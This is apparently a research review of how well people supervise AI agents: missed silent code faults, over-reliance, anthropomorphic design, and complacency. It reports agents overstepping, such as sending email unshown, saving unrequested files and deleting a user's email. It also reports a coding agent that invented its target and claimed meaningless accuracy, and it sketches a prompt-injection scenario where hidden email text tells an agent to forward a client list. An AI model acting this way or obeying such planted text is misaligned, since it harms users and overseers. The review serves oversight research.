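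Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the fault.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so the difference does not prove that looking for longer would have helped the others. Those who fixed the fault also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged supervision of agents by counting keystrokes could therefore rate the more careful staff as less careful. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate the two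 groups.

Participants with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent faults. The six beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Technical professionals had no such advantage against manipulated agents, possibly because knowing Python helps a person judge code but not the source of an agent's instructions.

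### A test that cannot expose the fault

In one task, the agent wrote a function that was supposed to calculate each member's bill by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The silent fault made it leave out refunds too. The table shows three tests a participant might run, with invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
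| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Running the first two tests takes real effort, and the second checks one of the task's rules, but neither gives the user any evidence about refunds. Asking the agent to "check the code" might not help either, since she would not know what it had examined. Only the third test exposes the fault, and she must then realise that the total should be zero, correct the code and test it again.

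Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task. Their counts account for all 43 misses.

| Where the attempt stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A test of a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Evidence of the fault, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
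| The participant recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

Neglect therefore explains few of the misses. In 28 of the 43, people did extra checks, but these could not have revealed the error. One participant ran the available tests and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found the same rule of thumb outside the laboratory, that passing tests guarantee correct code.

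The billing fault was the easiest of the six, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In the hardest task, the agent's function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11. Only 1 of 12 people fixed that, although their average confidence was 4.08. Testing overlapping classes or widely separated ones would not reveal the fault. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% mostly reflects which faults the researchers chose and can't be applied to other code.

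### What changed after people saw a failure

Participants fixed 27.8% of silent faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their results. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17, then 4.09), and those who had fixed the fault were still about as confident as those who had not.

Participants did not check more often in the second round, since about nine in ten had already been doing extra checks, but they seem to have checked better. In the first round, 11 of the 15 who produced evidence of the fault recognised it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the feedback, because everyone had received it and had also practised on three tasks. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion about experiments that may not persist in ordinary work.

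A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. When the silent fault came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, which would be a problem for users of agents that usually succeed.

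In their broader comparison, the researchers found no effect of visible failures. Users fixed about 39% of silent faults before a visible failure and 40% after one. The test was weak because the researchers sorted tasks by their order within a round, which we can infer because the percentages match 14 of 36 and 14 of 35 tasks. Half of the "before" tasks therefore came from the second round, when users had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

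### Telling correct code from incorrect code

*Looks Fine to Me* included tasks with correct code, but it does not report how often participants doubted that code or broke it while trying to improve it, so readers cannot calculate the participants' d′.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of a narrower task. In it, 86 Python programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result and raise an error if it is not. Each programmer judged ten assertions, half of them correct. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

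The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they did better than guessing, but not by much for people working in a language they knew. Some researchers propose that developers review assertions, a line or two about what the code should do, instead of the code itself, but this saves effort only if people can judge the assertions.

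### Prices, pizzas and tissue samples

People make similar errors when an agent works on the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to do three tasks with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Participants could edit its plan, take over the browser and try again. Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

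In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items but the cart held only two. The participant believed the log, though checking the cart would have taken seconds. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but still trusted it.

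One person saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that five were enough. Under a strict count, this would be a miss, but relying on the agent's result was sensible.

In a later part of the study, 12 other people judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. The published averages imply that with the agent's ordinary log, they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers and 2 of 24 right ones, for a d′ of about 1.5. That is better than the programmers did with assertions, though the materials were very different. These people were also told to decide whether each answer was correct, and many redid the task themselves. Few users would do that at home, because they use an agent to avoid doing the task.

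Specialists working on their own data may be better able to notice an agent's mistakes, because they know what would count as evidence. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent, on a real project. One step in this work is drawing boundaries around cells, which a scientist can check by laying the boundaries over the original image. All ten went back to images to assess the agent's work.

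Participants often had trouble getting the view they needed. The agent tended to return fixed charts, and four of the ten participants left the agent and opened their data in a separate image viewer. One waited 24 minutes for a working view after the first attempt failed. Since nobody planted faults or scored the results, the study can't measure how often users catch mistakes. But it shows that knowing where to look is not enough if looking is slow, as both the interface view and the cost-benefit view would predict.

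### Rejecting an agent that is right

Under-reliance is the opposite error: rejecting or redoing work that the agent got right. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both errors in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents over 24 matches. Each team drafted two agents as teammates. The players made 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer, with a different kind of question for each type of decision.

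In the first kind, any player or agent could interrupt the question to answer it. A wrong interruption lost the team points and barred all of its members from answering that question. Teams could not inspect an agent's answer before it was given, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent heard the opening clue about a man in a colourful top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

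The team decides whether to delegate before seeing the agent's output, so it has only its general view of the agent to go on, much like a user who decides whether to let an agent send emails without seeing the drafts. Players did fairly well. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and they captured an estimated 79% of what perfect timing would have earned. But 73% of mutings came too late, after the agent had kept losing points, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty. The same group of people therefore both over-relied on the agent, by muting it late, and under-relied on it, by muting it early.

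In the second kind of question, the team agreed on its own answer, saw both agents' answers, and then chose a final one. The team could therefore weigh the particular answer as well as the agent's record. Gor and colleagues report that teams whose own answer was wrong missed 3.7% of their chances to adopt a correct answer from an agent, while teams whose own answer was right let an agent mislead them in 1.5% of cases.

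Although these averages are low, teams failed to switch 60.7% of the time when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other agent had the right one. An earlier version of the paper, which reports slightly different rates, shows that this figure is based on only about 30 cases. In that version, teams confident in a wrong answer missed 16.9% of their chances to correct it, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. Its case counts add up to more than the 1,440 decisions, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

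The 1.5% counts only teams that gave up a correct answer, so it doesn't show that people rarely accept an AI's mistakes. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or was unsure of it, and then it adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so teams accepted many wrong answers. Accepting them was reasonable in a quiz, where a poor guess is better than no answer. A user who delegates a task often has no answer of her own to compare either, but a wrong booking or a faulty bill can cost her money.

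The players also heard the correct answers as they went along, and by the later rounds they had become much better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed. Many users of agents can't learn this way. In the programming study, participants didn't find out about faults that gave no visible sign until the researchers revealed the results.

Even clear feedback changes people's views slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people corrected grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between the three tasks. On each item, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the results warranted lowering an estimate from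 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have lowered it to about 70%.

People also carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one job to the next. Those who finished a job with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy at travel. These estimates were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's work, so how well an agent writes emails may lead people to check its flight bookings too little or too much.

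### Are people checking in the right places?

The programming study comes closest to an answer, but it tested only 36 people on short exercises, with faults the researchers planted because automatic checks would miss them. Real faults may be easier to spot, or harder because they lie in parts of a large project that nobody thinks to open. Current agents also make fewer simple errors than the study's scripted agent did, so users get less practice at finding them.

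Asking users about the dangers won't fill the gap. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of agents about different kinds of failure. Respondents thought that more severe failures were harder to notice, and those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who had not. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But users who missed a failure would not know they had experienced it, so the people who report having experienced one are mostly those who noticed it.

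A better test would use an agent's real work on projects that specialists had already examined closely, so the researchers would know which parts were faulty and which were sound. Participants would review that work, and the researchers would record which requirements each person tested. If people tested the faulty parts no more often than sound parts of equal length, they would be looking in the wrong places, however much they tested.

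Randomly assigning users to groups could then show why they miss faults. One group would receive a list of the requirements that the passing tests had not covered. If this group caught more faults without rejecting more correct work, the problem was that users did not know where to look. If they tested the right requirements and still missed the faults, the problem was interpreting the results. A second group would be paid for each fault they found, with a deduction for each false alarm. If payment alone led people to check the right requirements, they already knew where to look but had not thought it worth the effort.

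## Are human-like agents trusted more than they deserve?

People sometimes trust human-like agents more than they should, but the evidence for this is weaker than the level of concern suggests. Giving an AI system a name or a warm manner usually makes people describe it as more human, but much less often changes how far they rely on it. Two recent experiments, one with a warm chatbot and one with managers, found that human-like presentation led people to accept more incorrect work, though the second result held only for a minority of the managers. Neither experiment involved an agent that a stranger had manipulated.

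### Two theories of why people treat software as a person

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In one of their experiments, people who had just worked with a computer rated it more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, as though they were being polite to it. According to the theory, people can respond this way without believing that computers have feelings. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites a review that found users attribute beliefs and intentions even to systems they agree have none.

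*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that people are likely to see a human-like mind in something when knowledge about humans comes to mind more readily than a better explanation, when they need to understand and predict how it will behave, and when they want company. On the need to predict, *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. An agent that fails in puzzling ways might therefore seem more human, although nobody appears to have tested this with agents that act for users.

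The theories suggest different remedies. If people anthropomorphise agents because they lack a better model, explaining how agents work should help. If they are following social habits, they may understand the explanation but still treat the agent as a colleague.

### From a human picture to an unread email

Suppose an agent called Alex sorts a manager's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the client list to an outside address. Alex's human-like manner puts the list at risk only if several things happen in turn.

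| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Alex's name, tone or job title makes it seem more human. | Experiments have confirmed this, though the effect varies between countries. |
| The manager pictures an employee instead of a program. | Partly tested. The design of a product affects the role people say it plays. |
| She credits Alex with common sense, loyalty and an ability to spot a scam. | Mostly assumed. Researchers have asked about intelligence, feelings and shared values, but not about scams. |
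| She predicts that Alex will ignore the hidden instruction. | Assumed. |
| She checks Alex's work less carefully. | Tested for ordinary errors and wrong answers, with mixed results. |

Her prediction could be wrong, because Alex is vulnerable to prompt injection. But a realistic picture of an employee would not reassure her much, since people fall for fraudulent emails too. The manager would have to imagine an unusually shrewd employee, or not think about scams at all, to make that prediction.

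Li and colleagues name anthropomorphism as one reason people trust agents too much. But they did not compare more and less human-like agents in their simulated attacks, so their results cannot show that anthropomorphism caused anyone to miss an attack.

### Names, voices and a warm manner

The idea that human-like machines win more trust comes largely from older work on cars and robots. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises two of these experiments. Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, and Natarajan and Gombolay found that anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust in robots and compliance with them. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) report in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that the features in the driving studies included a name,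 a gender and a voice, which had nothing to do with how well the car drove. This work measured trust and compliance, so it does not show whether people became worse at catching a machine's errors.

A much larger experiment found no such gain in trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some people's chatbot had a human icon, a local equivalent of the name Alex, an informal tone and a varying response speed. For some, it was also warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. People who used the version with all these features rated it 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than those who used the plainest version.

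The researchers then measured trust through behaviour, by having each participant decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real rewards. The average was practically the same for the most and least human-like versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect. People wrote more to the human-like chatbot, so they had responded to its manner. The researchers suggest that trust stayed level because the human-like features had not made the chatbot seem more competent or closer to the user's own goals. If so, the reasoning about Alex fails at the step where the manager infers good sense and loyalty.

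Entrusting points to a chatbot after a chat about cooking is still very different from letting an agent send email. No answer in that game was right or wrong, so the experiment did not measure reliance on wrong output. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with four possible answers, and a chatbot that was wrong on three of the questions. The chatbot's answer appeared with each question, and participants could question the chatbot further or search the web.

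Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used one that gave the same answers in a warm style. The warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by saying it would be happy to explore the topic further. After adjustment for other factors, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with a 30% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 47% chance of agreeing with it from the warm one.

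Warmth also multiplied the odds of agreeing with a correct answer by about 1.9, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Its effect on agreement with wrong answers was similar, so warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them any worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth did not significantly lower the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

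Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people consulted ordinary websites. Of the 199 participants, 82 did so for every question and 63 for none, which resembles the fixed habits that Dizon and colleagues saw in students. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works on people subconsciously, but they did not test whether participants were aware of its influence.

The warm style combined praise, emojis and first-person offers of help, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of an agent saying "I". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used only text and note that a voice might produce a stronger response. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an AI financial adviser with an extroverted persona more, even though its guidance was worse. The finding does not show how much of the bad advice people would have followed with their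 own money.

There is even less evidence on apologies. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 study by de Visser and colleagues, in which people who saw an agent make errors lost less trust in it if it was human-like. This suggests that an apology like the one Summer Yue received might protect an agent's reputation after a failure, but a human-like manner is not the same as an apology. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare agents that make the same error and differ only in whether they apologise.

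### Tool, assistant or adviser

An agent's design can also suggest what job it does. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 online MBA students to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. Each student saw the same products on one of three static pages: ordinary search results, an AI-generated summary or a simulated conversation with a chatbot. Students ticked the roles they thought the system played, and the researchers used these answers to sort the students into three groups.

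The tool group had 125 students, the assistant group 139 and the adviser group 81. Seeing the conversation instead of ordinary search results raised the share of students in the adviser group from 17.4% to 31.3%. However, 78% of the assistant group had also ticked "tool", so a user who calls her agent an assistant may still think of it as software.

The experiment measured students' confidence in their choice and their intention to buy. In the tool and assistant groups, students who felt more in control were more confident. In the adviser group, the sense of control made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because people who take advice expect to give up some control. That would matter for agents, but the researchers did not assign students to the groups, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. None of the pages contained a planted error,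 and nobody could delegate the purchase, so the experiment did not test reliance on wrong output.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, the researchers assigned 470 Americans to watch a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, produced the same effect.

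In that second experiment, participants also answered eight difficult two-option questions, using answers from a fictitious AI system that was wrong half the time. People who had seen the companion video agreed with it 76.6% of the time and those who had seen the tool video 74.4%, a difference well within chance. Believing that an AI has more of a mind did not make participants rely on it noticeably more.

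The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, was more useful in that it made participants more sensitive to contradictions without making them reject more of the consistent answers. Half of the AI's answers contradicted themselves. Participants as a whole agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones, while those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. But this did not make them better at spotting wrong answers, because contradictory answers were as likely to be correct as consistent ones. It also would not help with a hijacked agent whose report is consistent but false.

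### When the agent is an employee

Some companies go further and give agents job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then tested whether the label affects how carefully managers check an agent's work. This test is closer to delegation than the chatbot experiments, although the managers reviewed finished drafts rather than supervising an agent as it acted.

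The analysis covers 813 managers, who had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions containing deliberate errors. One group was told that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another that they came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were identical across groups. The researchers scored each review on the share of errors found and the share of flags that pointed to a real error, so a manager could not do well by flagging everything.

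Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference. Among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts, it did.

| Managers in organisations with AI agents on their charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score, out of 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | about 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when a needless request cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
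| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

These managers did worse both at finding errors and at flagging only real ones, so this is better evidence of poorer judgement than the warm chatbot result. They also seem to have passed some of the checking to others. *Adding AI to the org chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes an interview in which a manager described how colleagues talk about an agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Nobody can discipline Kevin, so holding it responsible does not lead anyone to fix the problem.

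The extra requests for review may have done some good. In these organisations, the AI-employee label made managers more likely to ask for help when they had missed most of the errors and to refrain when they had not. The average manager found well under half of the errors, so part of this improvement would have followed from almost any increase in requests. A second reviewer could still catch what a careless first one missed, unless she assumes that the first has already checked.

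The result comes from a small part of the sample. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such organisations, there were only about 60 in each group. The researchers could not assign people to employers, so something else about these organisations may explain the effect, though AI use, industry and size did not explain it. The managers may also have had good experiences with AI employees at work, in which case checking less might have been sensible there, even if it was not in the experiment.

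Public accounts have been less careful. The consulting firm BCG, whose researchers co-wrote the study, summarises *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as showing that managers found 18% fewer errors, and cites a study of more than 1,200 managers. The summary does not mention that the March version of the paper found this kind of drop only in organisations that list AI agents on their org charts.

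### When a human picture lowers trust or improves supervision

An agent that seems to have feelings and intentions may also seem to have motives, which can make people suspicious. In the first video experiment, people who saw AI presented as a companion said they trusted its output less than those who saw it presented as a tool (4.31 against 4.77 on a seven-point scale). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that Japanese participants reported less trust in a chatbot with a human icon and informal tone but no added warmth, while in Brazil human-like design raised reported trust. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these national differences are tentative.

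Colombatto and colleagues found a similar split in people's behaviour. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their answers. Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for feelings took it slightly less often. The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem biased or unpredictable. They measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. Stated trust was again a poor guide to behaviour. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general but were no more likely to follow its advice.

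Thinking of an agent as a person might even improve checking, if the user also thinks of herself as its supervisor. In organisations that list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who believed that a human had written the drafts scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than those told that an AI tool had, though a gap that size could easily be chance. They did clearly better than managers told that an AI employee had written the drafts. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes the researchers, who describe AI employees as producers to whom people delegate work but who are "not monitored like human subordinates".

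The problem may therefore be that people apply the employee analogy only in part. A sensible manager gives a new employee limited access, reviews their first work closely and remains responsible for it. Wiles and colleagues recommend similar oversight for agents, with a named person accountable for each one and minimum standards for review, but they did not test whether this would restore careful checking.

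### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would have people supervise an agent that handles several inboxes, one containing a hidden instruction. They would approve or stop each action before it took effect, and the screen would show each message's destination so that a careful person could catch the attack. Half would see the agent described plainly as software, and half would see it presented as a named colleague that writes in the first person. Some people in each group would also read a short explanation that the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

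Before starting, all participants would predict what the agent would do if an email told it to forward a file. Suppose presenting the agent as a named colleague made people expect more resistance to the attack and lowered their d′. If the explanation removed both effects, the problem would be that people lack a model of how the agent works, as Epley and colleagues' theory suggests. If the explanation corrected the prediction but people still let more bad actions through, social habit would be the likelier cause, and designers would have to change how the agent presents itself. If the named colleague affected neither the prediction nor d′, companies could worry less about names and more about what the agent is allowed to do.

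With one attacked inbox per person, the study would need about 250 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of distinguishing a 15% catch rate from a 25% one. The researchers could add a second stage in which the agent makes an obvious mistake with every participant but apologises to only half of them, then count how many of its next actions each half checks.

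## Does experience correct trust or wear down checking?

People who use an agent for months could learn where it fails and check only the risky actions, or they could stop checking after a long run of successes. Both happen, and the outcome seems to depend mainly on whether people see the failures. Trust slowly moves in the right direction when experimenters reveal every result. If failures are rare or hidden, people have little to learn from, and they can check less without feeling any less careful.

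### Plant operators and simulated pilots

The worry that experience wears down checking is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised it about industrial plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for trouble. If almost nothing happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to it for more than about half an hour, and operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

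Operators also lose the knowledge they would need in an emergency, because it develops only through use and feedback. Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that quietly works around its own errors hides them in the same way. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

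*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

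After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were much worse at catching its misses than people using the changeable one. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so consistency seems to have dulled attention even when the routine was unreliable. Without the steering and fuel tasks, people detected failures very efficiently with either type of routine. They could still monitor the routine, but gave it less attention when they had other work.

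That second result matters for agents because people delegate so that they can do something else. A user who watches her agent constantly might catch most of its mistakes, but she would save no time. Complacency also differs from approval fatigue. Repeated prompts are enough to cause approval fatigue, but a user can become complacent even about an agent that never asks her anything. Practice alone does not cure complacency either. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it affects experts as well as beginners.

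### Why rare failures teach so little

Suppose each action an agent takes has a 1 in 500 chance of failing. The chance that a user sees no failures in her first 100 actions is (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The chance that she sees none in her first 500 is still about 37%, and she would need about 1,500 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

These figures assume that she notices every failure. In the experiment with planted errors, programmers fixed only 39% of the silent faults. If she notices failures at that rate, her chance of seeing nothing wrong rises to about 92% after 100 actions and 68% after 500.

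A clean record need not make her overconfident about the agent's average failure rate. If she began by treating every rate as equally likely and then reasoned perfectly, 100 clean actions would lead her to expect about one failure in 102, which is about five times the true rate. But she can't learn where the failures are. Suppose half of them occur in emails to outsiders, which make up 5% of the agent's actions. Those emails then fail once in 50, while everything else fails once in 950. In 500 actions, the agent sends only 25 such emails, and there is a 60% chance that none of them fails. She could use the agent for weeks without seeing that one kind of action is 19 times as risky as the others, and she needs to know this to match her trust to the risk of each action.

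### Learning when every answer is revealed

In a preregistered experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave people much better conditions for learning. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on questions about images. Each of the 240 participants did ten items of each kind, in varying order, making 7,200 decisions in all. After each item, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

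To judge how far an estimate should move, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held it. Before each task, they asked what she would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what she would believe if it were wrong. From her replies they calculated n₀, the number of past answers her first estimate was worth. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her estimate should then change after answer number t by

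(outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a participant expects 70% accuracy in grammar and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. If the AI then gets three of ten right, the formula gives a new estimate of 50%. Participants typically moved only about half as far, which would leave her at about 60%. Since n₀ came from their own replies, they also moved less than they had implied they would. Errors in measuring n₀ could exaggerate this gap, and the strictest analysis excluded many replies as too inconsistent, though looser analyses gave similar results.

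People also carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task into the next. Once the researchers controlled for that estimate, the AI's true accuracy in the earlier task had no further effect. The researchers treat this carry-over as a bias, because a rational person should start afresh with an unrelated task. That is a little harsh, since participants could not know that the three accuracy levels had been set independently, and a real agent that is careless with travel plans may well be careless elsewhere. The same reasoning becomes risky when people apply it to something like resistance to prompt injection, because a well-written email is no evidence that an agent has it.

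Participants with higher estimates of the AI were only somewhat more likely to delegate to it. An estimate 20 points higher went with about 40% higher odds of delegating, which would raise a delegation rate of 50% to about 58%. Participants who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. Those who generally trusted automation more also started with higher estimates of the AI, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale, and because participants updated their estimates so slowly, these initial differences could last.

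Real agents seldom offer such clear evidence, because the user may not see the correct answer unless she checks.

### Students who wanted to be asked first

People can treat some actions as more dangerous than others without long experience. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. None had used it before. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

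| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Choose the final version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students lost trust in the agent at the email task, yet they were content to let it carry on with the assignment, which Pochampally and colleagues had classed as the task with the highest stakes. They conclude that trust falls when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not lower it. The two tasks are harder to compare than this suggests, because in the assignment task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. Students also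 thought the agent had done worst on the email, which could account for some of the lost trust. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that everyone did the five tasks in the same order.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, although many thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked first. They describe the agent as going beyond what students would have authorised, but sending the email was not clearly overreach, because the task was to draft and send one. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail". Students seem to have realised only afterwards that, for them, telling the agent to send an email was different from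 approving a particular message.

The schedule is a better example of the agent doing more than anyone asked. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder as well as answering them. The file did no harm, but they learned from it that the agent could do things they hadn't asked for, which a successful answer alone would not have shown them.

Users might therefore learn from regret, at least about actions they can see. This study can't show whether the lesson lasts. Average trust returned to 3.95 on the next task. The students may have sensibly limited their distrust to sending email, or the shock may have worn off, as the programmers' alertness seemed to after a visible failure. The students also reported what they wanted from the agent, but nobody tested whether they would read a confirmation request if they got one every day.

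Their preferences are compatible with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry a general view of an agent's competence from task to task but decide separately which actions it should take alone. If so, many well-written drafts would not necessarily persuade someone to let the agent send them.

### Finishing the work without learning that it is wrong

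Professionals can feel that a session with an agent went well when it did not. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of a large technology company 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which staff will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a measure of leaving from data such as working patterns, then "predicted" that measure from the same data, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

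Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, including four with above-average expertise in data science. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work at the end (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with it, but their work was no better. Nobody told them about the flaw during the session. In ordinary work, a user in this position would count the task as another success and see slightly more reason to check less next time.

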